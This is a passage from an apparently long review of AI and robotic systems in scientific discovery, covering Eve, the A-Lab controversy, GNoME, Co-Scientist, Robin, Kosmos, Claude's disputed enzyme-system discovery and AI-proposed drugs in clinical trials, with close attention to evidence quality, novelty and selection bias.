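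Two teams, working months apart in the same laboratory, treated two lines of breast cancer cells with each drug and measured the gene's activity. For 43 of the 74 statements, at least one team found a statistically significant change in at least one cell line. Roper and colleagues call these results "repeatable", but this is a low standard, because each statement had up to four chances to pass and a change in either direction counted. If each test had a 5% error rate and none of the drugs had any effect, about 14 of the 74 would pass by chance. Some of the 43 results contradict the original paper. For example, resveratrol, a compound found in plants, lowered the activity of a tumour-suppressing gene in both cell lines, whereas the paper had reported an increase.

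The more useful figure is 22, the number of results that matched the direction of change reported in the original paper. Six of these were "reproducible", meaning Eve found the effect in the cell line the paper had used, and 16 were "robust", meaning Eve found it in a different one. One claim is in both groups, so the 22 results cover 21 claims. The study doesn't show that the other claims are false, because cell lines change as laboratories grow them and Eve used one standard procedure instead of each paper's own methods.

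Roper and colleagues estimate that testing the remaining statements would take five years and $10 million, or $278 per statement. They compare this with a manual project to reproduce cancer research, which cost about $53,000 per completed paper. The work was very different, however. The manual project involved repeating each paper's main experiments and corresponding with its authors, while Eve can only test claims of the form "this drug changes the activity of this gene". Eve also depended on the software that read the papers. When people checked the 43 repeatable statements against their sources, they found that four were not in the papers. The experiments still found a significant effect for all four, and the team counts two of them as lucky discoveries.

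### The A-Lab

Adam and Eve measured growth and gene activity, which an instrument reports as a number. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had the harder job of identifying what it had made. Its robots mix powders, heat them and examine the product to try to make inorganic compounds that exist only as computer predictions. In November 2023 its developers announced that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

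In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) chose target compounds from the entries marked as theoretical in the Materials Project, a public database of known and predicted compounds. Software trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each target. Robots baked each mixture for four hours, ground up the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. If the scan showed that less than half of the powder was the target, another program used the reactions seen so far to suggest a better recipe. The lab tried 353 recipes, and about 30% produced their target.

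The atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays at particular angles, so the scan produces a series of peaks. Their positions depend on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. For each target, the team trained a neural network on simulated patterns of known compounds with the same elements and a simulated pattern of the target, because the lab had no measured one. The team then combined the predictions of a hundred variants of the network to identify the compounds in the powder. Another program estimated how much of each compound was present by adjusting the calculated patterns to match the measurement as closely as possible, a procedure called Rietveld refinement.

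Within months, chemists at Princeton and University College London checked the results by hand and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered nothing new. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), identifies atomic disorder as the main problem. The Materials Project predicts perfectly ordered crystals, in which every element has its own positions, but in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random. Chemists already knew disordered versions of many of the targets, and the A-Lab had probably made those.

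One target, for example, an ordered compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, should produce an X-ray peak at about 21 degrees. The A-Lab's sample had no such peak, but it matched a disordered mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for years. Five other products were probably relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used. Some of these contain elements that scatter X-rays so similarly that even the best software could hardly have distinguished an ordered crystal from a disordered one using the scan.

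Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab paper classed as full successes:

| Problem | Products affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measurement very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
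| The identification is correct, but the compound was already known | 3 |

They argue that anyone claiming to have made a new material needs to seriously try to explain the same data with known materials, not just look for signs of the target. They admit that their own analysis is weaker because they didn't have the original measurements and had to reconstruct them from the published graphs. They don't claim that their alternative fits are definitive.

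The A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) replied in *Author Correction* that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the work. By their account, the platform had been right about 36 of its 40 reported successes, and the X-ray data were inconclusive for the other four. They dropped one more compound because it had been in the training data, so the official result is now 36 of 57. They also changed "novel materials" in the original paper's title to "inorganic materials".

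The critics were right about novelty, and Szymanski and colleagues now state that earlier experiments had reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. It is less clear whether the lab made the intended compounds. The team, which had the original data, reports that in all 36 cases no satisfactory fit is possible without the target, but it counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. The figure of 36 is therefore reasonable evidence that the robots can follow a recipe and make roughly the intended compound, but much weaker evidence about whether the predicted crystals exist.

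The dispute also shows how the effort of checking can shift from scanning to interpreting the results. A scan takes eight minutes, but finding out what the scans meant took a line-by-line critique by one group of specialists, a manual reanalysis by another and a further round of peer review.

### Hundreds of thousands of predicted crystals

The A-Lab had cross-checked its targets against predictions from Google DeepMind, and another paper in the same journal described DeepMind's system, GNoME. GNoME had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures and listed 384,870 of them as stable, which its developers called an "order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". These predictions were checked by a computation that used quantum mechanics to estimate whether each crystal has lower energy than the alternatives.

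Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. They drew ten entries at random from the list of stable structures and found that each matched the structure of a known crystal. About 11% of the whole list contains radioactive elements such as actinium, which exists only in minute quantities and has no industrial use in compounds of this kind. They would call the entries proposed compounds rather than materials, because nobody had shown that any of them does anything useful.

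Ten is a small sample. If a quarter of the crystals on the list had completely new structures, a random draw of ten would miss all of them about 6% of the time. A crystal can also have a familiar structure but a new composition, and many chemists would count that as a new compound. Cheetham and Seshadri expect the list to contain some real novelties, and they consider the underlying approach sound.

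Their most telling evidence covers the whole list. Crystals are classified by their symmetry. The four most common classes in GNoME's list make up about a third of it, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common classes lacks one, and it accounts for 1% of structures. The likely cause is again disorder. The calculations describe crystals at absolute zero, where atoms settle into neat arrangements, but real synthesis happens in a hot furnace, where atoms tend to mix. Comparing the two distributions takes little effort and no experiments. The comparison can't show which predictions are wrong, but it strongly suggests that many are.

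Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tested such predictions by trying to make 34 metallic compounds that the Materials Project and two similar databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together in an electric arc, which is quick and inexpensive, and compared each product's X-ray pattern with both ordered and disordered models. Only three compounds (9%) formed a predicted ordered structure and were also new. A fourth had a new structure, but not the predicted one. Ten formed disordered versions of the predicted structure.

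This success rate isn't directly comparable to the A-Lab's 63%, because the compounds, the methods and the definition of success all differ. A compound that fails to form in an arc furnace might still form by another method. The rate also depends heavily on how people choose the candidates. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a single well-understood family, and another that made none of 15 in a less familiar one.

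A better screen may take little effort. The team ran each formula through an existing model that estimates the probability of atomic disorder from the composition alone. None of the targets that the model rated as probably disordered formed the predicted structure.

### Language models at the controls

Adam's software could propose only one kind of hypothesis and plan one kind of experiment. Language models are more flexible because they can read a manual, write code for an instrument and change the plan when something goes wrong. Early examples from 2023 were Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to plan chemical reactions and run them on liquid-handling equipment, and ChemCrow, which gave a language model 18 chemistry tools. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, notes that ChemCrow carried out selected syntheses within a workflow designed by experts. It also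 describes a 2025 study of agents that operate an atomic-force microscope, in which models that were good at answering questions about the field were not always good at using the instrument.

In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) put a group of language-model agents in charge of equipment that grows thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. Over 18 experiments, the agents made highly crystalline films and kept revising a written account of how temperature affects the crystals. They concluded that crystallization begins abruptly at a threshold temperature and works best between 650 and 690°C. One campaign of 18 experiments is weak support for a general rule, but another laboratory can test this one by growing films inside and outside that range.

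Optics also suits this approach. In *Vision-Language Agents for Active Perception in Optics Laboratories* (2026), models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash worked on aligning real optical equipment, such as an interferometer, by interpreting visual input and choosing the next adjustment. The instructions they were given described the final arrangement and how to verify it. The goal of such a task is known in advance, so the model doesn't have to come up with an explanation that might be wrong.

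Explanations are harder to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, points out that an assay shows whether a result occurred but does not test the model's explanation for it. It also does not test whether the finding is new. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), models design their own experiments in simulated laboratories, where most of the results come from real data. The best model averaged less than 50 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting a mechanism without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. Adam made the same kind of mistake with glutaminase, and the A-Lab made it with disordered crystals.

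### The work left to people

Some of the remaining human work is manual. A technician kept Adam supplied and ideally stayed nearby, because the machine could run for only a few days without help. People load the A-Lab's vials and crucibles, refill its powders and clean its sample holders. They also fix its hardware problems, which occurred at an average rate of about 3.9% across its stations over a year and a half. Slow reactions caused 11 of the A-Lab's 17 failed syntheses, and the researchers obtained two more targets by grinding failed samples by hand and reheating them at higher temperatures. Better machinery could take over most of these jobs.

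Judgement is harder to replace. People decided which enzymes, drugs and crystals were worth studying, and they stepped in when the A-Lab's software couldn't fit an X-ray pattern. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 automated systems in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* and warn that a laboratory can increase its output without strengthening the evidence for its claims. They recommend separate counts of attempted experiments, valid experiments and independently confirmed claims. The A-Lab's headline figure counted claims that nobody outside the project had yet confirmed.

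People also still have to check whether a result is new, and even careful people get this wrong. Di Gianluca and colleagues knew about the A-Lab dispute and screened out known compounds before they began, relying mostly on the databases' own labels. They later searched more thoroughly and found that earlier papers had reported three of the compounds they made. One of the three was already in the standard database of known crystals, but the Materials Project had labelled it "theoretical".

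## Laboratory tests of hypotheses proposed by language models

People who test hypotheses proposed by language models mostly pick a few from a list and test them by hand, usually on cells in a dish. Few of the hypotheses reach an automated laboratory. Google, Anthropic and the non-profit FutureHouse have all announced discoveries based on hand testing since early 2025. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know what the system proposed, who chose the proposals to test, what the assay measured, how many passed and failed, what the researchers compared them with, and whether the idea was new.

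### Leukaemia drugs from Google's Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that run on Google's Gemini models. A scientist enters a research goal, some agents propose hypotheses, and others criticise them. The system then ranks the hypotheses in a tournament of simulated debates, each comparing two hypotheses. The winner of each debate gains points under the Elo system, which is also used to rank chess players, and further agents refine the highest-rated hypotheses.

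In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) found that the ratings kept rising the longer the system ran, but these ratings come from the system's own judgements and are only a proxy for quality. Biomedical experts also ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 research goals, with 1 as the best rank. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, compared with about 2.5 for every system if the experts had ranked at random.

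Laboratory tests are better evidence. Most of the tests in the table concerned acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. The team tested whether each drug stopped four lines of leukaemia cells from growing, and used one line of non-cancerous cells as a control. The table also includes a test on liver fibrosis, the scarring that builds up after long-term injury.

| What Co-Scientist proposed | Who chose what to test | Result |
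|---|---|---|
| Drugs for AML | Cancer specialists, from the 30 top-ranked candidates | 3 of 5 inhibited the cells |
| Drugs for AML with no earlier laboratory evidence | Experts, from the top of a second list | 1 of 3 inhibited the cells |
| Drug combinations for AML | The research team | 2 of 7 had a clear combined benefit in both cell lines tested |
| Targets for liver fibrosis drugs | Experts, from the top-ranked targets | Drugs against 2 of 3 reduced scarring |

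A caption in the paper states that laboratory experiments verified all of Co-Scientist's hypotheses. The text of the same paper reports the failures.

Binimetinib, one of the first five drugs, had the most impressive result. It inhibited three of the four leukaemia lines at doses as low as 2 nanomolar, and inhibited the control cells only at much higher doses. But a trial published in 2019 had already tested the drug in patients whose AML had resisted many earlier treatments, and it had done little for them.

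Co-Scientist suggested giving the drug to newly treated patients instead, because it might change how they respond to chemotherapy. Yet in a later analysis, which Gottweis and colleagues describe as successful, the system identified frail patients who had already had many treatments as the group the drug suits best. The trial had produced disappointing results in a similar group. A drug can evidently pass the cell test years after doing badly in patients.

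The one success among the supposedly new drugs was KIRA6, a research chemical that blocks a protein called IRE1α. The team measured the dose that halves the growth of each kind of cell. It was 10 nanomolar for the leukaemia line KG-1a and 180 for the control cells, an 18-fold gap that Gottweis and colleagues emphasise. The other leukaemia lines were much less sensitive, at 144 nanomolar for NOMO-1, 870 for HL-60 and 1,750 for MOLM-13. KIRA6 therefore harmed the control cells at a far lower dose than it harmed two of the four leukaemia lines.

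The failures are also uncertain. Gottweis and colleagues show that the two unsuccessful drugs, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, had little effect on MOLM-13, the cell line least sensitive to KIRA6. A drug that works only on cells like KG-1a could have looked like a failure in MOLM-13.

Even the success with KG-1a doesn't confirm Co-Scientist's explanation for it. KIRA6 also strongly inhibits KIT, a protein implicated in some leukaemias, as Mahameed and colleagues reported in 2019, so the cells may have stopped growing for a reason unrelated to IRE1α. Other researchers had already explored IRE1α as a target in AML, though not with KIRA6. Co-Scientist found that work and rated its own idea as moderately novel, which seems about right. But KIRA6 is not an approved medicine, so it lacks the main advantage of repurposing, an established safety record.

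### Liver scarring and an unpublished answer

A Stanford laboratory tested drugs for liver fibrosis on organoids, tiny lab-grown models of the liver that contain several cell types. The three targets that experts chose from Co-Scientist's list all help control which genes are active. One of the drugs that worked, vorinostat, is already approved to treat a cancer.

Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, notes that the study assessed 25 drugs, so how much Co-Scientist helped depends partly on how often the other 22 worked. The novelty of the result is also disputed. When Google first publicised it, Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the drugs were already well known to reduce fibrosis.

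Co-Scientist's best-known result involved no new experiment because researchers already had the answer. José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell but needs a tail from a virus to get into a new cell. The Imperial team had worked out why the same cf-PICI turns up in quite different species of bacteria. It borrows tails from many kinds of virus, which lets it enter many kinds of bacteria. Before publishing this, they put the question to Co-Scientist, and in two days its top-ranked hypothesis was the same explanation.

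Gottweis and colleagues write that the system had only minimal background information. Michael Le Page reported in New Scientist in March 2025 that this background included a 2023 paper from Penadés's own group, whose title included the finding that these elements steal virus tails to spread. Penadés accepted that all the pieces had been published, though scattered, and credited the system with putting them together.

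Both descriptions can be true. Going from "it uses virus tails" to "it uses the tails of many different viruses" is a real inference, of the kind Swanson made with fish oil, but it is a much smaller step than working out the mechanism from nothing. The other weakness is that this test covered only one question. If Google had collected fifty unpublished findings from fifty laboratories and reported how many of them Co-Scientist ranked first, the result would be much better evidence of how often the system is right.

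### Robin and macular degeneration

Unlike Co-Scientist, FutureHouse's system Robin analyses the results of the experiments it suggests and uses them to plan the next ones. People still do the laboratory work. Robin's test case was dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Support cells at the back of the eye normally swallow and break down debris, and Robin proposed treating the disease by making them swallow more.

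According to Thakur, the researchers ran initial experiments, and Robin recommended a closer look at cells treated with Y-27632, a compound that blocks enzymes called ROCK. Measurements of gene activity in those cells showed that *ABCA1*, a gene whose protein moves fats out of cells, was more active. Robin then identified two more candidates, ripasudil and KL001. Ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma, became the main result and also raised *ABCA1* activity.

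Robin proposed that ripasudil makes the cells swallow more, and that this protects a patient's sight. The experiments tested only the first claim. The second is harder to test because the disease develops over years and experiments on cells in a dish can't measure sight. Similarly, showing that fish oil thins the blood wouldn't show that it helps people with Raynaud's. *ABCA1* is a further clue about how the drug might work, and researchers could test it by switching the gene off to see whether the drug still has its effect.

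Ripasudil had not been proposed for dry macular degeneration before, according to Robin's developers, Ghareeb and colleagues (2025), but it was a fairly natural drug to try once Y-27632 looked promising. Both drugs block ROCK, and doctors already use ripasudil in people's eyes. This similarity may make the idea more useful, since under Smalheiser and colleagues' trade-off, a small departure from what has already worked is less surprising but more likely to work again.

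### Kosmos and the accuracy of its reports

Kosmos, from FutureHouse's commercial spin-off Edison Scientific, works mainly on existing data. It can spend up to 12 hours analyzing a dataset and searching the literature before it writes a report. Each report contains many separate claims, and the developers measured how many were right, which is still rare in this field.

Mitchener and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had scientists assess 102 statements, and the scientists judged 79.4% of them accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements about data analysis and 82.1% for statements about the literature, but only 57.9% (11 of 19) for statements that combined the evidence into an interpretation. With so few interpretations, their true accuracy rate could plausibly lie anywhere between a third and four fifths, but the gap between them and the other statements is larger than chance would usually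 produce.

A reader can check a data analysis by rerunning the code and a statement about the literature by reading the cited paper, but checking an interpretation takes expert judgement and perhaps a new experiment. Kosmos was least accurate in its interpretations, which are what make a report worth reading but take the most work to check.

A report can be mostly accurate and still reach a wrong conclusion, because errors accumulate. If a conclusion depends on five statements, each with an independent 85% chance of being right, all five will be right only about 44% of the time.

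Mitchener and colleagues also present seven discoveries, three of which match findings from manuscripts that Kosmos did not access while it ran. They describe the other four as new. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out that for systems such as Robin and Kosmos, human researchers still specified the problem, supplied the data and decided what would count as success.

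### The proposals nobody counted

Three of the five leukaemia drugs tested were successes, but that 60% hit rate may not hold for the full list of 30, because specialists chose those five as the most promising. Based on these tests, the list's hit rate could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the other 25 drugs would have worked, to 93%, if all of them would have.

The experiment also can't show what the specialists would have achieved without the list. They might well have thought of binimetinib, since a trial had already used it on the same disease. A better experiment would run three sets of drugs through the same assay: some that specialists picked from the AI's list, some they picked without it, and some drawn at random from the list. The staff doing the measurements shouldn't know which drug came from which set. The random set matters because so many chemicals stop cancer cells from growing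 in a dish. It would show how good the list was before specialists selected from it.

A control group would add perhaps ten drugs to an experiment that is already set up, so the extra expense would be small. Gottweis and colleagues say that large-scale validation is infeasible, and that is surely right for animal studies or trials, but most laboratories could test a modest control group of drugs in a cell assay.

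Selection also happens between projects, when only some teams publish their results. If twenty teams each test three AI proposals, and only one proposal in ten works, there is about a 43% chance that at least one team will see two or more successes. If only that team publishes, readers will see an AI system that was right at least two times out of three.

Protein design provides an example of properly counted laboratory results. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude designed binders (proteins meant to stick to a chosen target) for 15 targets. Two outside companies made and tested them. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that Claude found a working binder for 14 of the targets, and that when it designed for all 15 in one session, 26.7% of the designs from one model and 22.6% from another worked. Anthropic also reports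 that Claude beat human experts on some of the targets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

A reader can see how often the protein designs failed, though a protein that binds its target is still a long way from being a medicine. Checking the designs is easier because binding is a simple property and a laboratory can test many designs at once. Anthropic observes that most recent discoveries by AI have come in areas where verification is relatively fast.

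Elsewhere in biology, journals publish few negative results. Gottweis and colleagues list this among Co-Scientist's limitations, since the system can't learn from failures that nobody reported. Those failures can be very useful for training. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on chemists' unpublished failed experiments chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did.

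They add a reason to expect the problem to get worse. They asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two areas of science and got similar ideas. If hundreds of laboratories ask such models for suggestions, many will get the same ones and, without a record of what has failed, repeat each other's failures.

Bisht and colleagues want a central repository where researchers register AI-generated hypotheses in advance. This would help only if researchers also record which hypotheses they tested and what happened. A model can produce ten thousand hypotheses in an afternoon, and we can't learn much about how good they are until some are tested.

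The evidence in biomedicine consists mostly of individual successes reported by teams that built the systems or worked closely with the builders. In August 2026 Zitnik and her co-authors still described the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back as "often anecdotal". That seems a fair description of Co-Scientist and Robin. Work on both systems has shown that language models can propose ideas worth testing, but we still know little about how many ideas a laboratory must test to find a good one.

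### A CRISPR-like pattern in viruses

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compared it with CRISPR, the bacterial immune system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, and said that Claude had needed only high-level direction. The claim was soon disputed, and the dispute helps separate three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a pattern exists, whether it does anything, and whether anyone had seen it before.

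In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) explains that Anthropic's scientists gave Claude a single brief, to find new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents then spent about 21 hours searching a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. One agent carried out each task and a second reviewed it. The agents together gathered about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

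One agent made the discovery during a side investigation. While reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the copies and looked for similar arrangements in known systems and published papers before writing up the find. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene beside it, and 3 to 21 evenly spaced copies of a stretch of DNA.

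Anyone with the viral sequences and ordinary software can check with very little effort whether the repeats exist, and nobody in the dispute has suggested that they don't.

Experiments to find out what the system does have only begun. Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats give rise to a set of distinct short RNA molecules. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The repeats probably have a function, since they produce so much RNA. But the scientists had not shown that the enzyme is active, or that it acts on these RNAs. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) confirms from Anthropic's technical report that the function was still unknown in early October.

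Anthropic expects something important by analogy with the few known systems that share this combination of features, all of which cut, copy or paste DNA. This is a reasonable basis for doing the experiments, but a handful of examples is little to base a prediction on.

CRISPR shows how long the next stage can take. Japanese researchers described its odd repeats in 1987, but experiments did not establish that it protects bacteria from viruses until 2007, and scientists first programmed it to cut chosen DNA in 2012. Many odd repeats never lead to anything comparable. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) quotes one biologist's widely shared post, which argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Faster experiments and better models should shorten those 25 years considerably, but researchers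 will still have to do that work.

Claude filed 19 reports, and Anthropic announced one discovery. The outcomes of the other 18 reports are missing, and readers would need them to judge how well Claude spots promising systems.

### Who had seen it before

Within days, the computational biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He had come across them in unusually large phages in 2022, and the team had nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He said they had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published any of it.

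Mestre had already worked in this area. He and Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, co-wrote *UG/Abi* (Mestre, Gao and colleagues), which describes a large family of bacterial reverse transcriptases. He told CNN that Claude's result was "essentially the same finding" as his team's (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

The dispute was bitter because the Copenhagen team had been using Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished results with it in the process. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had used those conversations to train later models. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. Anthropic also said it knew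 of no earlier published work describing ART.

Mestre has not accused Anthropic of deliberate copying and accepts that he cannot prove it. He thinks it is more likely that human knowledge guided the search more than the announcement suggested, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

There is some support for that view. People chose to look at reverse transcriptases. Bot Mutiny also points out that Anthropic's announcement limits the scientists' role to the first prompt and the laboratory work, while the technical report describes a second phase in which the scientists directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. But the first phase, which produced the report about the repeats, ran without human intervention. The agent's notes suggest that it found the pattern in the DNA it was examining. It could still have had a hint from its training,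 but there is no evidence of one.

Leakage and priority are separate questions. Even if Claude had never seen Mestre's work, the Copenhagen team could still have found the pattern first. Anthropic's statement about published work doesn't contradict this, because Mestre's claim is about unpublished work. Outsiders can't yet settle the matter because they haven't been able to compare his drafts with Anthropic's preprint.

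Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that many people in the field knew about these systems. Anthropic had acknowledged from the start that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned that a Stanford team had found a somewhat similar system. Anthropic presented only the repeats and the partner gene as new.

If Mestre is right, his work makes the pattern more credible and the discovery less new. The pattern is more credible because two groups finding the same thing independently is good evidence that it is real. When Co-Scientist reproduced the Imperial team's unpublished result, Google could use the match as evidence of the system's ability, because the question was whether it could reach a correct answer. Anthropic had claimed a discovery, and a match with someone else's unpublished work weakens that claim.

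Checking whether a biological finding is new therefore takes separate work, because an assay does not test for novelty. Claude searched the literature before filing its report, which is a sensible first step, but a literature search cannot find unpublished work such as a doctoral student's drafts. Gottweis and colleagues warn that Co-Scientist may also miss earlier published work behind paywalls, because it relies on open-access papers. The remaining check is to ask specialists, as Kostoff recommended for literature-based discovery. Judging by Shipman's remark, asking a few people who study these enzymes might have led Anthropic to make a more modest announcement.

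But specialists have a reason not to answer an AI company that competes with them in research. Mestre has said that he will stop using Claude. If other biologists start keeping their unpublished work from AI companies, those companies will have more trouble finding out whether their systems' discoveries are new.

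## Clinical trials of treatments proposed by computers

Binimetinib inhibited leukaemia cells in Google's experiments, but a trial years earlier had found that it did little for patients. Randomised trials measure the benefit to patients, which a cell test can only suggest, but they are the slowest and most expensive check in medicine. Few treatments proposed by computers have completed a large one. The clearest success is baricitinib, an arthritis drug that the London company BenevolentAI proposed for COVID-19 in February 2020.

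### An arthritis drug for COVID-19

BenevolentAI had built a knowledge graph, a database of known relationships among drugs, proteins, diseases and biological processes. In January 2020 the graph held little about the new coronavirus, so the company used software to add about 40,000 relationships from recent papers on coronaviruses. *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021) describes the 48-hour search that followed.

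The scientists searched the graph for the human proteins most closely associated with the infection, found 556, and mapped how these interact. After they refined the map with a literature search on how viruses enter cells, they noticed a small cluster of proteins that cells use to take in material from outside, a process the virus might also be using to get in. They added more proteins from that process, and others involved in inflammation, because the immune system overreacts in severe COVID-19. Then they searched the graph for approved drugs that act on both processes and found 16.

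Choosing among the 16 drugs took knowledge of pharmacology. Nine bound the enzymes involved in viral entry too weakly to block them at normal doses. Sunitinib bound them strongly, but patients on a standard dose have too little of it in their blood to reduce inflammation. Baricitinib seemed able to limit both viral entry and inflammation at the usual dose, because it blocks AAK1, an enzyme that helps cells take in material, as well as JAK1 and JAK2, which carry inflammatory signals.

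Like Swanson's idea about fish oil, the proposal combined facts that were already published. Doctors prescribed baricitinib for its effect on inflammation, and according to *Recent progress in discovery of novel AAK1 inhibitors*, chemists had reported in 2016 that it inhibits AAK1. There was also good reason to doubt the proposal, because baricitinib blocks signals that help the body fight viruses and could have made patients worse.

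### What the baricitinib trials found

The first large randomised trial, ACTT-2, gave 1,033 hospital patients the antiviral drug remdesivir plus either baricitinib or a placebo. *SARS-CoV-2 and Coronavirus Disease Mitigation* reports a median recovery time of 7 days with baricitinib and 8 without. The recovery rate was 1.16 times as high with baricitinib, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.32, so the benefit could have been close to zero. Among the 216 patients who needed high-flow oxygen or a breathing mask, recovery took 10 days with baricitinib and 18 without. Among the 223 patients who received steroids, baricitinib made no difference to recovery time.

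The COV-BARRIER trial tested adding baricitinib to standard care, which included steroids for 79% of patients. Within 28 days, 62 of the 764 patients on baricitinib died, compared with 100 of the 761 others, a reduction of 38%. But the trial missed its primary endpoint, a combined measure of death and worsening illness, so the result on deaths needed confirmation.

*Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2022) reports a British trial with 8,156 patients. Baricitinib reduced deaths within 28 days by 13%, from about 14% of patients to 12%. The benefit was real, but only a third of the reduction seen in COV-BARRIER. A trial the size of ACTT-2 would have had about a one-in-six chance of detecting it. The meta-analysis *Efficacy and safety of baricitinib for the treatment of hospitalized adults* pooled 3,010 patients and found faster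 recovery but no clear difference in deaths by day 14.

The trials provide much less evidence about why the drug works. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* reports that laboratory tests confirmed that baricitinib inhibits AAK1, but patients could have benefited from its effect on inflammation alone. Another trial, ACTT-4, gave all patients remdesivir and compared baricitinib with the steroid dexamethasone. Its sponsor stopped it early because it was unlikely to find a difference. Smith and colleagues, who worked for BenevolentAI, suggest that baricitinib's antiviral effect mattered less in this trial because remdesivir was already acting against the virus. A simpler explanation is that baricitinib and dexamethasone both suppress the immune system.

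Baricitinib is also a single success, picked out after the results were known. Smith and colleagues mention another team that used a knowledge graph to identify 41 approved drugs that might treat COVID-19. Of these, steroids helped patients and hydroxychloroquine generally didn't. As far as Smith and colleagues knew in 2021, nobody had tested the rest in randomised trials for COVID-19.

### Why the answer came so quickly

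The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised baricitinib for emergency use in November 2020, nine months after BenevolentAI published its proposal. Doctors already knew the drug's doses and side effects, so researchers could skip the animal studies and the first safety trials, as *Current Status of Baricitinib as a Repurposed Therapy for COVID-19* points out. Hospitals had more than enough patients, and most of them recovered or died within weeks, so researchers didn't have to follow them for a year, as they often must with a chronic disease.

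The trial networks were also already running. ACTT-2 followed an earlier trial of remdesivir in the same programme, and RECOVERY was a platform trial, which tests several treatments under one set of rules and can add a new one without starting again. Even with these advantages, none of which came from AI, the largest trial's result did not appear until 2022.

### A new molecule for lung fibrosis

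Rentosertib has had none of those advantages. Insilico Medicine designed it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Patients survive an average of three to four years after diagnosis, according to PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, and existing drugs can only slow the damage.

Insilico's AI software ranked possible targets using data from scarred tissue and picked TNIK, an enzyme involved in several processes that drive scarring. Other AI software then generated molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from the target to a drug candidate ready for formal safety studies, and that a first trial tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people.

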